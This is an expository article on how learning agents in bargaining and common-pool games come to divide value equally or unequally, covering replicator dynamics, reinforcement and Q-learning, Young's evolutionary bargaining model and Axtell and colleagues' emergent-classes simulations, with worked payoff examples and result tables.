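# When Learning Agents Divide Fairly: Equal Splits, Reciprocity and Exploitation in Bargaining and Common-Pool Games

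## What counts as a fair division among learning agents?

Learning agents, in this field, are decision-makers that must share something repeatedly and that change their behaviour according to what they gain. They may be simulated traders, organisms whose offspring inherit their habits, or computer programs trained by reward. They may have to divide money, a set of goods or a pasture, and no outside authority sets the shares. The agents may settle on equal parts, one side may end up with most of the value, or they may clash for so long that everyone loses. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied what determines the outcome, mostly using a few very small games.

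### The games

In the demand game, also called the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of a total at the same time. If the two shares add up to no more than the total, both players get what they named, and otherwise both get nothing. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) allows only three demands, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the total, and many later models use the same numbers. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

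| | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Demand 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If one player demands 50 and the other demands 30, each gets what they demanded and 20 goes to waste. If the other player demands 70 instead, neither gets anything.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 30 of 100 points. A responder who rejects this offer gives up 30 points and deprives the proposer of 70, which is why O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, treats rejection as a kind of costly punishment.

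In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects instead of dividing a pie. With O'Connor's numbers, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The game isolates exploitation, which means gaining at the expense of a partner who keeps cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players meet round after round, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing so, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Against a permanent defector, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each every round. Tit-for-tat is a form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not.

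A common-pool resource is a stock that anyone can harvest, where each unit taken leaves less for others and harvesting too fast stops regrowth. For example, a pond might hold 100 fish, with the survivors of each season doubling in number, up to 100. If two boats catch 25 fish each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If one boat catches 50 while the other still catches 25, only 25 fish remain, and the next season starts with 50. A catch of 25 each would then empty the pond permanently.

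### Equilibrium and efficiency

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The three in the table are 50 against 50, 30 against 70, and 70 against 30. Two demands of 30 are not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to 70 and gain 40. Demands of 50 and 70 are not one either, because the player demanding 50 gets nothing and could get 30 by demanding 30. If the players may name any whole number from 1 to 99, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and a player who asked for less would get fewer points.

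An outcome is efficient when no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. All three equilibria in the table are efficient, so efficiency is no basis for choosing among them, and the players prefer different ones. A game with several efficient equilibria over which the players have opposed preferences is a bargaining problem. Ranking the three equilibria for the pair as a whole requires a welfare function, such as the sum of payoffs or the lowest payoff. The one-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, and both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

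The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria too. If the responder would refuse anything under 50, the proposer does best to offer exactly 50, and the responder loses nothing by this policy because it never has to reject an offer. The same holds for a threshold of 20 or 60. Standard theory narrows these equilibria down by backward induction, which starts from the last move. A responder offered 1 point gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so it accepts. The proposer foresees this and offers 1. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is optimal at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In the demand game both players move at once, so backward induction can't rule out any of the possible divisions.

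### What people do

People do not play the minimal-offer equilibrium. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent and a mean rejection rate of 16.2 per cent. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual benchmark that most offers lie between 40 and 50 per cent and that about half of responders reject offers under 20 per cent.

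Offers vary considerably around those figures. Among the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues describe, 21 participants in Peru offered 26 per cent on average, and 11 in Japan offered 51 per cent. The size of the pie has little effect. Going from the smallest to the largest, relative to national income, lowers the offered share by less than six percentage points. Inexperienced players offer more than experienced ones, which is relevant to the study of learning agents.

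*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) reports a mean offer of 41.5 per cent in pooled data, but the mean of the lowest offers that responders say they would accept is only 27.1 per cent. This gap is hard for theory to explain, because in any Nash equilibrium the two numbers would roughly coincide, since a proposer who knew the threshold would offer no more than that. A model that reproduces generous offers but not this gap matches only part of human behaviour.

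### How the agents learn

The games specify the payoff for each combination of moves but not how behaviour changes in response, and models differ greatly on this.

**Imitation.** Agents copy others who earn more, or, in the biological reading, strategies that earn more leave more offspring. In a large population the replicator equation describes the result:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

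Here x_i is the fraction of the population that uses strategy i, f_i is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average over everyone. In a population where a quarter demand 30, half demand 50 and a quarter demand 70, a demand of 30 always earns 30. A demand of 50 succeeds three times in four and averages 37.5, and a demand of 70 succeeds one time in four and averages 17.5. The population average is about 30.6, so the demand of 50 spreads and the other two become less common. Zheng and colleagues report that imitation accounts for only about 62 per cent of people's strategy choices in experiments. Imitation also requires agents to see what others earn, and often they cannot.

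**Best reply to remembered play.** Each agent in the model of Axtell and colleagues remembers what its last several opponents demanded, uses the frequency of each demand to estimate how likely the next opponent is to make it, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability it picks at random instead. An agent that remembers three demands of 30, five of 50 and two of 70 expects 30 from asking for 30, 40 from asking for 50 and 21 from asking for 70, so it asks for half. These agents do not plan for how partners will respond.

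**Payoff reinforcement.** A still simpler agent keeps a running score for each of its own moves and need not know that it has an opponent. In the version that Weisbuch (2017) applied to the 30/50/70 game in *Persistence of discrimination*, every score shrinks by a fixed fraction after each round, and the agent adds its payoff to the score of the move it just played. A parameter sets how strongly the agent favours high-scoring moves. If the fraction is 5 per cent and an agent always gets half the pie by demanding half, the score for that demand levels off at 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

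**Q-learning.** This rule adds foresight. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation, or state, s. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow, later rewards included. After every move the agent updates the entry it used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The reward just received is r and the new state is s′. The learning rate α sets how strongly one new experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. Suppose the entry for demanding 50 is 20, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The demand succeeds and yields a reward of 50, and the highest entry in the next state is 40. The new value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (50 + 0.9 × 40) = 26.6. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε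 it picks one at random.

An agent can learn to reciprocate only if the modeller includes information about its partner's behaviour in the state. If the state includes the partner's last move, for example, the agent can learn to respond differently to good and bad offers. A plain Q-learner is also a naive learner, meaning that it maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, even though they are learning too.

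**Policy gradient** methods adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions directly, without needing a table of values. A set of adjustable numbers determines how likely each action is in each state. After a trial, the method shifts these numbers so that actions that brought more reward than usual become more likely and actions that brought less become less likely. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table or the short list of numbers with a neural network, so agents can learn in settings with far too many states to list.

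The choice of learning rule can change who carries the burden, even when the group does well either way. Zheng and colleagues describe work on the minority game, in which an odd number of agents choose between two options and those on the less crowded side win. Under suitable settings, all but one of the Q-learners coordinated by falling into fixed habits, while the remaining agent kept switching, which benefited everyone except itself. Agents using a policy-gradient rule also coordinated well, but each kept choosing almost at random.

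### Three meanings of fairness

Whether the second group was fairer depends on what "fair" means. The narrowest meaning is an equal outcome in one round, such as a 50-50 split in the demand game. This is easy to check, but it is useless for anything that only one agent can have at a time.

For those cases, researchers look at outcomes over time. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, discuss the Battle of the Exes, a two-player game in which matching choices pay nothing and differing choices pay 3 to one player and 2 to the other. Every round that pays anything pays the players unequally, but players who alternate average 2.5 each. In a companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the same team defines perfect alternation for n agents as each agent winning exactly once in every run of n consecutive rounds. This is stricter than requiring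 equal totals, because two agents who win in the order A, B, B, A win equally often, but neither can predict when its next turn will come.

Agents can earn nearly equal totals without taking turns well. The team had Q-learners race for a prize that paid 100 to a sole winner and nothing to anyone if all arrived together. With three or more agents, reward fairness (the average agent's total divided by the highest total, one of several indices of equality) was above 0.92, but the same agents scored worse on measures of turn-taking than agents moving at random. With two agents, one took over the prize. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), however, pairs of Q-learners did learn to alternate in a simultaneous-choice version of the Battle of the Exes, given a discount factor above 0.995, a low learning rate and more than 100,000 rounds, compared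 with about 25 rounds for human pairs.

The remaining meaning concerns what an agent wants. Inequity aversion is a term in an agent's reward that penalises differences between its own payoff and others' payoffs. For two agents, the form given in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) comes down to

$$u_i = r_i - a\,\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - b\,\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

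where a weighs the pain of having less than the other and b the discomfort of having more. Consider a proposer who could keep 70 or 50 and knows that the responder will accept either. With b = 0.25, keeping 70 is worth 70 − 0.25 × 40 = 60, which still beats the 50 from an equal split. Only when b exceeds one half does the proposer prefer to share equally. An agent can therefore dislike inequality and go on producing it.

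Agents that take turns receive unequal rewards in every round, so penalizing inequality within each round would punish them for an arrangement that is fair over time. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less.

### Conventions, norms and preferences

Agents with no such term in their reward can also settle on equal shares, often because equal division has become a convention. A convention is a pattern of play that each agent does best to follow as long as the others follow it, though another pattern could have served. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the examples of driving on the right and of David Hume's two men in a rowing boat, who fall into a common stroke without agreeing on one. A population in which everyone demands 50 because everyone expects 50 is following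 a convention, and so is a population in which one recognisable group always demands 70 and the other always 30.

A norm is a convention together with the responses, such as refusal or retaliation, that leave anyone who breaks it worse off. Offering half in the ultimatum game becomes a norm once responders reject lower offers. Usage varies. Axtell and colleagues apply the word to any pattern that perpetuates itself, while Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe an account in which people conform only if they expect others to conform and believe that others think they ought to. A Q-table does not represent beliefs about what anyone ought to do, so for the simpler learners the word can only describe behaviour.

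O'Connor warns against inferring psychology from a model of behaviour, since any cause of the behaviour would fit the model equally well. Economists have had the same argument about people, with some attributing equal offers to inequity aversion and others to social norms. The question is easier to settle with artificial agents, because the experimenter can swap the partner. Suppose a proposer that learned to offer half because responders kept rejecting lower offers is now paired with a responder that accepts anything. If the proposer cares only about its own payoff and keeps exploring, its offers should fall towards the minimum, whereas a proposer with b above one half will keep offering half.

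## Why do agents in demand games so often settle on equal shares?

The 30/50/70 game can be solved by hand. Suppose the members of a large population meet at random, and fractions l, m and h of them demand 30, 50 and 70. A demand of 30 always earns 30. A demand of 50 fails only against a demand of 70, so it earns 50(1 − h) on average. A demand of 70 succeeds only against a demand of 30, so it earns 70l on average. Under the replicator equation, a demand becomes more common when it earns more than the population average.

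### Equal division and its rival

When nearly everyone demands 50, an agent asking for 30 gets 30, and an agent asking for 70 gets almost nothing. Both demands die out, so equal division is stable.

In the other stable outcome, nobody asks for half. Low and high demanders earn the same when 70l = 30, so l = 3/7 and h = 4/7. If low demanders become more common than that, high demanders earn more and spread until the balance returns. An agent demanding 50 in this population would succeed three times in seven and average 21.4, while everyone else averages 30, so the demand for half can't spread. The population loses 40 per cent of the available points. In 16 of every 49 encounters two high demanders meet and get nothing, and in 9 of every 49 two low demanders leave 40 points unclaimed.

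All three demands earn 30 when 50(1 − h) = 30 and 70l = 30, which gives h = 0.4, l = 3/7 and m of about 0.17. A population at exactly this point would stay there, but the point is unstable. With slightly fewer high demanders, asking for half earns more than 30 and spreads, while with slightly more it earns less than 30 and declines. The point lies on the border between two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome. A population split evenly among the three demands starts on the side that leads to equal shares, because half earns 33.3, the low demand 30 and the high demand 23.3. A population with 40 per cent low demanders, 10 per cent asking for half and 50 per cent high demanders starts on the other side, where half earns only 25, the least of the three, and disappears.

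The philosopher Brian Skyrms ran simulations of this kind for his book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* reports that equal division evolved in them from a larger share of starting points than any other stable state, under a broad range of conditions. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* puts that share at about 62 per cent when the starting point is random, so more than a third of populations end up somewhere else.

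These models also assume that a demand passes intact from one agent to the next. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) objects that the outcome looks very different once one considers the genes behind such dispositions. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defends the replicator equation as a model of cultural evolution by imitation. An agent that copies a successful neighbour can copy the whole demand, so the genetic objection is much weaker when the models are read as describing imitation.

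### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms found that equal division does far better if agents tend to meet others who behave as they do. Suppose that with probability r an agent meets someone who makes the same demand, and otherwise meets a random member of the population, where l and h are the shares of low and high demanders. The low demand still earns 30. The high demand now earns 70(1 − r)l, because it gets nothing against other high demanders, and the demand for half earns 50(1 − (1 − r)h). In the mixture of low and high demanders, a newcomer asking for half therefore averages 50(r + 3/7), which exceeds 30 when r is above 6/35, or about 17 per cent. Above that threshold, agents demanding half can invade the mixture, and only equal division remains stable.

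It isn't obvious why agents would tend to meet their own kind, and they might do the opposite. If high demanders could seek out low demanders, they would earn more than under random matching, which would favour the wasteful mixture. Geography is one reason similar agents might meet. If agents bargain with their neighbours and also copy them, neighbours come to resemble each other without anyone choosing partners.

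In *Bargaining with neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) modelled agents on a grid who bargained with their neighbours and imitated the successful ones. These agents almost always reached fair division, and did so very quickly, whereas the replicator model of bargaining with strangers sometimes failed to reach it.

Agents settle on equal shares partly because a block of half-demanders keeps earning the same, while high demanders earn less once their neighbours copy them. Suppose each agent plays the 30/50/70 game with its eight neighbours and then copies whichever neighbour (or itself) earned most. An agent deep inside a block of half-demanders earns 8 × 50 = 400. A high demander just outside a straight edge of the block earns nothing from the three half-demanders it touches, so it earns at most 5 × 70 = 350. The half-demanders along the edge therefore don't switch, because their highest-earning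 neighbours are the half-demanders behind them. Farther away, a high demander surrounded by low demanders can earn 8 × 70 = 560, but its neighbours then copy it, and soon they earn nothing from one another.

*The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* also proves a sufficient condition for convergence to fair division in spatial models. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* uses another spatial model to answer D'Arms and colleagues, who argued in 1998 that their own model undermined Skyrms's account.

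Whether agents settle on equal shares depends as much on imitation as on playing with neighbours. Freeborn's *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games* describes results from J. McKenzie Alexander's 2008 book on the same kind of grid. When agents copied the best performer they could see and occasionally tried something random, populations were almost certain to settle on the fair division. When agents instead chose the best reply to their neighbours' demands, random experiments could break up clusters of agents making fair demands. For example, suppose four of an agent's neighbours ask for 50 and four ask for 70. Asking for 50 earns the agent 200 in total and asking for 30 earns it 240, so it switches to 30, however well the neighbours asking for 50 are doing.

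### Conventions that survive mistakes

So far the starting point has determined the outcome. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist Peyton Young considered agents who keep making occasional mistakes, so that any convention eventually breaks down and another replaces it. He asked which convention they would follow most of the time.

In Young's model, the players come from two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each round, one member of each population plays the demand game. Each player draws a random sample of the other side's recent demands. Like the agents of Axtell and colleagues, it then makes its best reply to that sample or, occasionally, a random demand. As these random demands, or mistakes, become very rare, the process spends nearly all its time in certain outcomes, which are called stochastically stable.

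Suppose that landlords habitually get 70 and tenants 30, and that everyone samples ten past demands. If a landlord's sample contains seven tenants who asked for 30 and three who asked for 50 by mistake, demanding 70 brings an expected 49 and demanding 50 brings 50, so the landlord switches to 50. Other landlords may draw the same records and do the same. As their new demands enter the record, tenants start asking for 50. Three mistakes can therefore end the unequal convention, but ending the equal one takes at least five. An agent who is used to getting half must see five mistaken demands of 70 in its sample before asking for 30 is clearly better, since four produce a tie. If mistakes become ten times rarer, three at once become about a thousand times rarer and five at once about a hundred thousand times rarer. Unequal conventions therefore break down much more easily than the equal one.

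The side with the larger share concedes sooner because a clash costs it more, while giving up one step costs it proportionally less. The general result follows from the same comparison. Let x be the landlord's share of a pie of size 1, u(x) the landlord's utility and v(1 − x) the tenant's, and let the possible demands lie a small step d apart. If tenants start asking for one step more, a landlord concedes once the fraction of bold demands in its sample exceeds roughly d·u′(x)/u(x), which is the proportional loss from conceding. With a sample of k_A records, this takes about k_A·d·u′(x)/u(x) mistakes. The corresponding number for tenants, who sample k_B records, is k_B·d·v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). A convention is only as robust as the smaller of the two numbers. Since the landlord's number falls as x grows and the tenant's rises, the smaller one is largest where they are equal:

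$$k_A\,\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = k_B\,\frac{v'(1-x)}{v(1-x)}$$

This is the condition for maximising u(x)^(k_A) × v(1 − x)^(k_B). With equal samples, the division that meets it maximises the product of the two utilities, which is the Nash bargaining solution for players who get nothing if they disagree. John Nash derived that solution in 1950 from principles that a reasonable agreement should satisfy. Young's agents don't follow such principles or know each other's utilities. The division they settle on matches Nash's solution approximately, and the match improves as the step between possible demands shrinks.

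If the two sides have the same utility function and the same sample size, each gets half. If utility is proportional to money but the sample sizes are 12 and 8, the side with the larger sample gets 60%, because more mistakes must coincide in a larger sample before a player changes its demand. Risk aversion reduces a side's share. With equal sample sizes, a side whose utility is the square root of its share gets a third when the other side's utility is the share itself.

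Other variants change the weights but keep the general form. In *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences* (Robles, 2010), an agent's discount factor acts as its bargaining weight, so being more patient increases its share. If the sides are otherwise alike and have utility proportional to money, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 would again produce a 60/40 split. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) lets some agents anticipate the other side's best reply and respond to that. This sometimes gives an advantage, but the Nash solution remains the unique long-run outcome if everyone is equally informed about past play.

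### Different mistakes, different divisions

Young treats all mistakes as equally likely, although mistakes that reduce an agent's payoff more should be rarer. The logit rule captures this by making the probability of each demand proportional to e^(βπ), where π is the demand's expected payoff and β determines how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Mistakes may also be biased in one direction. For example, a landlord might experiment only with demands that would benefit landlords if they became common.

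Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, worked out all four combinations. Equally likely mistakes lead to the Nash solution whether or not they have a direction, and so do undirected logit mistakes. Directed logit mistakes lead to a different division. Let s be one side's payoff and f(s) the most that the other side can then get. The Nash solution satisfies f(s)/s = −f′(s), while the new one satisfies

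$$\left(\frac{f(s)}{s}\right)^2 = -f'(s)$$

When the Nash solution gives the two sides unequal payoffs, the new solution always lies between it and the point where their payoffs are equal. In the example with one risk-averse side, the less cautious side gets 66.7 per cent of the money under the Nash solution, about 64.7 per cent under the new one, and would get 61.8 per cent if payoffs were equal. This is because under undirected logit mistakes, some moves away from equal payoffs come from mistakes by the side that loses from them, which directed mistakes rule out.

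Some evidence suggests that people's mistakes tend towards the option they prefer. Hwang and Rey-Bellet cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which 2.25 per cent of subjects deviated when the best reply was the option they preferred, and 20.85 per cent deviated when it was the option they liked less. This bias matters only when the two sides differ, since all these rules select equal shares for identical players.

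A bigger problem for all such results is that the waiting times between conventions can be enormous, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet note that they get longer as the population grows. An unequal convention that will eventually give way may still last longer than anyone could observe, as it can in the simulations by Axtell and colleagues.

### Two learners who invent their own demands

Young's agents have a record of what others did, whereas agents that learn by payoff reinforcement have only the payoffs from their own moves. *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games* (Freeborn, 2022) models reinforcement learners without a fixed set of demands. Two agents bargain repeatedly, and each can at first demand only everything or nothing. A further option, the mutator, invents a new demand at random between 0 and 1. Every option starts with a weight of 1, and an agent chooses among its options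 with probability proportional to weight. When the two demands fit within the total, each agent adds what it received to the weight of the demand it used, so a successful demand of 0.3 gains 0.3 in weight. The mutator's weight never grows, so agents invent new demands less often over time.

Freeborn ran this simulation 10,000 times, with 100,000 rounds per run. The average demand was 0.46 and the average reward 0.42, so the pair wasted about 15 per cent of the pie. A player's average reward fell between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 46 per cent of cases. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 0.20, as large as in a 60/40 split.

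Early luck explains much of the inequality. If one player succeeds a few times with a demand of 0.7, that demand gains weight quickly, and the partner is then rewarded mostly for demands of 0.3 or less. But the poorer player's weights grow more slowly, so it keeps inventing new demands for longer. When these clash with the richer player's high demand, that demand earns nothing, which pushes the pair towards an equal split. The push weakens as the weights build up, and many pairs get stuck before they reach equal shares.

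Forgetting can lead agents towards equal shares, depending on what they forget. In one version, each agent has a 30 per cent chance per round of losing one unit of weight from one of its demands, most likely the heaviest. A demand of 0.2 then gains at most 0.2 per round and, once it dominates, loses 0.3 on average, so it fades. Demands above 0.7 can't last either, because they need a partner who accepts less than 0.3. The share of average rewards between 0.4 and 0.6 rose to 66 per cent, and average rewards rose to 0.47. In another version, where each agent is equally likely to forget any of its demands, the average gap grew to 0.26. An unlucky agent can lose its high demands before reinforcing them, which leaves its partner free to demand more.

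In the follow-up paper on trade-offs, Freeborn varied the amount of forgetting systematically. He again used 10,000 runs per setting, but each run lasted only 10,000 rounds. Efficiency is the part of the pie that the players receive. Fairness is 1 minus the gap between their average rewards. The table gives results for the version that mostly erodes heavy demands.

| Chance of forgetting per round | Efficiency | Fairness |
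|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A moderate amount of forgetting improves both fairness and the total payoff. Beyond that, fairness rises only because the agents stop learning. At a forgetting rate of 0.50, even a demand for half loses weight as fast as it gains it, and the players make nearly random demands. Two random demands are compatible half the time, and each then averages a third of the pie, so the expected total is 1/3 of the pie. Neither player gets ahead of the other, but they haven't agreed on a fair split. The fairness score would be perfect even if both players got nothing in every round.

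The version that forgets all demands equally also shows a trade-off at low rates of forgetting. Raising the chance of forgetting from 0 to 0.14 increased efficiency from 0.78 to 0.90 but lowered fairness from 0.81 to 0.74. The agents clashed less often because one of them had settled for a smaller share. Limiting memory to the last 20 rounds instead lowered efficiency to 0.72 and raised fairness to 0.94. Efficiency and fairness reliably increased together only in a narrow middle range of experimentation. Freeborn concludes that such models can explain how intuitions of fairness evolved only if real evolution operates in that range.

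### Learners who predict their partner

An inductive learner, unlike a reinforcement learner, predicts what its partner will do next. The standard version, fictitious play, works like Young's rule, except that the agent bases its forecast on the whole history of one particular partner's demands.

In the 30/50/70 game, half is the best demand for such an agent if it expects less than 40 per cent of demands to be high and not too many to be low. Across all possible forecasts, weighted equally, half is the best demand in about 46 per cent of cases, 30 in about 33 per cent and 70 in about 21 per cent. Two learners who both start by asking for half will do so forever, since every round makes each more confident that the other will ask for half again. A learner who starts at 30 and a partner who starts at 70 will also repeat their demands forever, for the same reason. Equal division therefore has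 an initial advantage, but these learners cannot leave an unequal split once they reach it.

Freeborn (2022) lists Peter Vanderschraaf's 2018 work on inductive learning among the studies in which fair division has the largest basin of attraction, though other equilibria remain possible. Freeborn adds that agents are less likely to reach the fairest equilibrium as the number of available demands increases.

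*Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) describes agents that estimate how a partner's next demand depends on their own current one, so they can take into account that a high demand today may provoke a high demand tomorrow. Each agent's reward combines its own profit with a measure of how fully the two players use the available money, and the weight on that measure can differ between agents. The agents learned to coordinate their demands, clashed less often and made more money individually. The added measure doesn't itself favor equal shares, though, because a 70/30 split uses the money as fully as an equal one.

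### Does the set-up build in the answer?

A sceptic could say that these models produce equal shares because their designers built that result in. The players are identical, and they can demand only half or one of two other shares.

The menu does matter, though it does not always favour half. If the demands of 30 and 70 are replaced with a low demand L and a high demand 100 − L, half beats the low demand only while the fraction of high demanders stays below 1 − L/50. With demands of 10, 50 and 90 the limit is 80 per cent, so equal division is very hard to dislodge. With 45, 50 and 55 the limit is only 10 per cent. The rival mixture of low and high demands wastes 80 per cent of the pie in the 10/50/90 game but only 10 per cent in the 45/50/55 game, where everyone averages 45. A menu with close alternatives makes exact equality fragile, but the mixture that replaces it is nearly equal and nearly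 efficient.

Freeborn's learners could invent any demand, and they still ended up near half more often than far from it, though the results were widely spread. Restricting them to multiples of 0.05 changed little. Limiting agents to a few possible demands is partly a modelling convenience, but it also has some empirical basis. Freeborn cites records of sharecropping contracts, which tend to divide the crop by simple fractions and to keep doing so as circumstances change.

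The objection about symmetry is stronger when all players belong to one population. Half is then the only demand everyone can make without waste, because two larger demands exceed the total and fail, and two smaller ones leave some of it unclaimed. The standard deviation of average rewards fell from 0.13 to 0.05 when Freeborn drew both players' demands from a single shared pool instead of giving each player its own.

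Between two separate learners, symmetry ensures only that neither side is ahead on average over many runs. The average signed difference between Freeborn's players was 0.00, but in a typical run one of them was ahead by a fifth of the pie. Any pull towards an equal split in this setting comes from the learning itself, because the player with less keeps experimenting and the player with more loses most from a clash. The second effect also operates between unequal players in Young's model, but there it leads to splits of 60/40 or one third to two thirds, depending on which player has the larger sample and which is more risk-averse.

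## When do populations stay in conflict, or let one group take more?

In the 30/50/70 game, a population can get stuck in a wasteful mixture of high and low demands. Axtell and colleagues studied how long learning agents stay in that state and what changes once they can tell each other apart. Each agent plays about one game per period and chooses its demand in response to those of its last few opponents, with occasional random errors.

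### Trapped in conflict

With 100 agents, a memory of 10 and an error rate of 0.2, the result depends on the starting memories. After 80 periods of one run, nearly everyone expected others to demand 50, and so asked for 50. After 150 periods of another, the population was in a "fractious state", in which agents asked for either 30 or 70. This state lasted for more than a billion periods, and the average agent got about a quarter of the pie, half of what equal division would have given it.

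An agent that has never met a demand for 50 has no reason to make one, because asking for 70 succeeds against the same opponents and earns more. It asks for 70 if more than 3/7 of the opponents it remembers asked for 30, and for 30 if fewer did. Agents switch between the two demands as their memories change, so no agent permanently wins or loses in the fractious state.

In the fractious state, agents demand 50 only by mistake, about once in 30 games at an error rate of 0.1. These demands must make up more than 17 per cent of an agent's memories before 50 becomes its best reply, even if the other memories are as favourable as possible. A short memory can exceed that share by chance. In a long memory the share stays closer to the average, and the chance of exceeding 17 per cent falls roughly exponentially with the memory's length.

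Several agents must switch to 50 at about the same time, so that they keep giving each other new experiences of 50. If only one agent switches, its partners soon forget the encounter. Larger populations need more agents to switch together, so the waiting time grows exponentially with population size too.

With only 10 agents, an error rate of 0.1 and a memory of 13, the population took over 100,000 periods on average to reach equal division. With a memory of 18, it took about a million, so a society that lasted 1,000 periods would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of reaching it. Equal division is stochastically stable in this model, as it is in Young's, but that result describes behavior over a much longer time than any real population would last. Axtell and colleagues call this broken ergodicity, meaning that the process could in principle reach any state but in practice stays in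 one region for longer than the society exists.

### A label with no meaning

The population was then divided into 50 "dark" and 50 "light" agents. The label has no effect on payoffs or abilities. All agents have a memory of 20 and an error rate of 0.2, but they remember dark and light opponents separately and can treat them differently.

A 70/30 convention can't sustain itself within a single group because every member would have to play both roles. If everyone expected a demand for 70, everyone would ask for 30, and the expectation would be wrong. With light and dark labels, each group can take one role. Light agents who expect dark agents to ask for 70 do best to ask for 30, since asking for 50 would get them nothing. Dark agents then learn to expect 30 and do best to ask for 70.

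A modest difference between the groups can start this process. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) gives an example with demands of 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. Suppose 60 per cent of Blues but only 30 per cent of Greens ask for 6 when they meet the other group, and everyone else asks for 4. A Blue who asks for 6 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and averages 4.2, which is more than the guaranteed 4 from the lower demand. A Green who asks for 6 averages only 2.4. High demands therefore spread among Blues and die out among Greens.

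Axtell and colleagues display four outcomes, which differ only in their random starting conditions.

| Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between groups | Periods elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Equal shares | Equal shares | 150 |
| Equal shares | Conflict | Equal shares | 150 |
| Equal shares | Equal shares | Dark 70, light 30 | 225 |
| Equal shares | Conflict | Dark 70, light 30 | 260 |

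The last outcome is the worst for the light agents. They get 30 from dark partners and, if conflict again yields about a quarter of the pie, 25 from each other. Agents meet both groups equally often, so light agents average about 28 while dark agents average 60. All light agents would gain if they split equally with each other, but no single agent can bring that about.

In the very long run, equality both within and between groups is again the stochastically stable outcome. The transition to it from the last outcome in the table was too rare to time, even with 10 agents of each kind, a memory of 10 and an error rate of 0.1. Under comparable conditions, unlabelled populations took only on the order of a thousand periods to escape from conflict.

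Weisbuch (2018), in *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, disputes that classes "emerge" in such models. His agents reinforce demands that have succeeded, and one group comes to dominate the other only if the agents' initial preferences already lean that way. He therefore speaks of the persistence of discrimination. The learning rule seems to matter, since chance differences are enough to separate the groups when agents instead reply to remembered demands.

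### Neighbours in place of labels

Agents who always meet the same neighbours can settle into unequal roles even when they carry no labels. Weisbuch placed reinforcement learners on a 33-by-33 grid and found areas of equal division next to areas that mixed high and low demanders. When each learner had four neighbours, high and low demanders alternated in the unequal areas like the squares of a chessboard. A high demander surrounded by four low demanders earned 0.7 of a pie per game, and each of those neighbours earned 0.3.

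With eight neighbours each, the agents formed stripes, in which a high demander had six low demanders and two high demanders as neighbours and earned 0.525 on average. In a chessboard pattern, it would have had four of each and averaged 0.35.

These patterns are very stable. In the chessboard pattern, a low demander makes a different demand about twice in a thousand games, and a high demander less than once in a million. Poorer agents experiment more, as in Freeborn's simulations, but a low demander surrounded by high demanders earns nothing when it asks for more.

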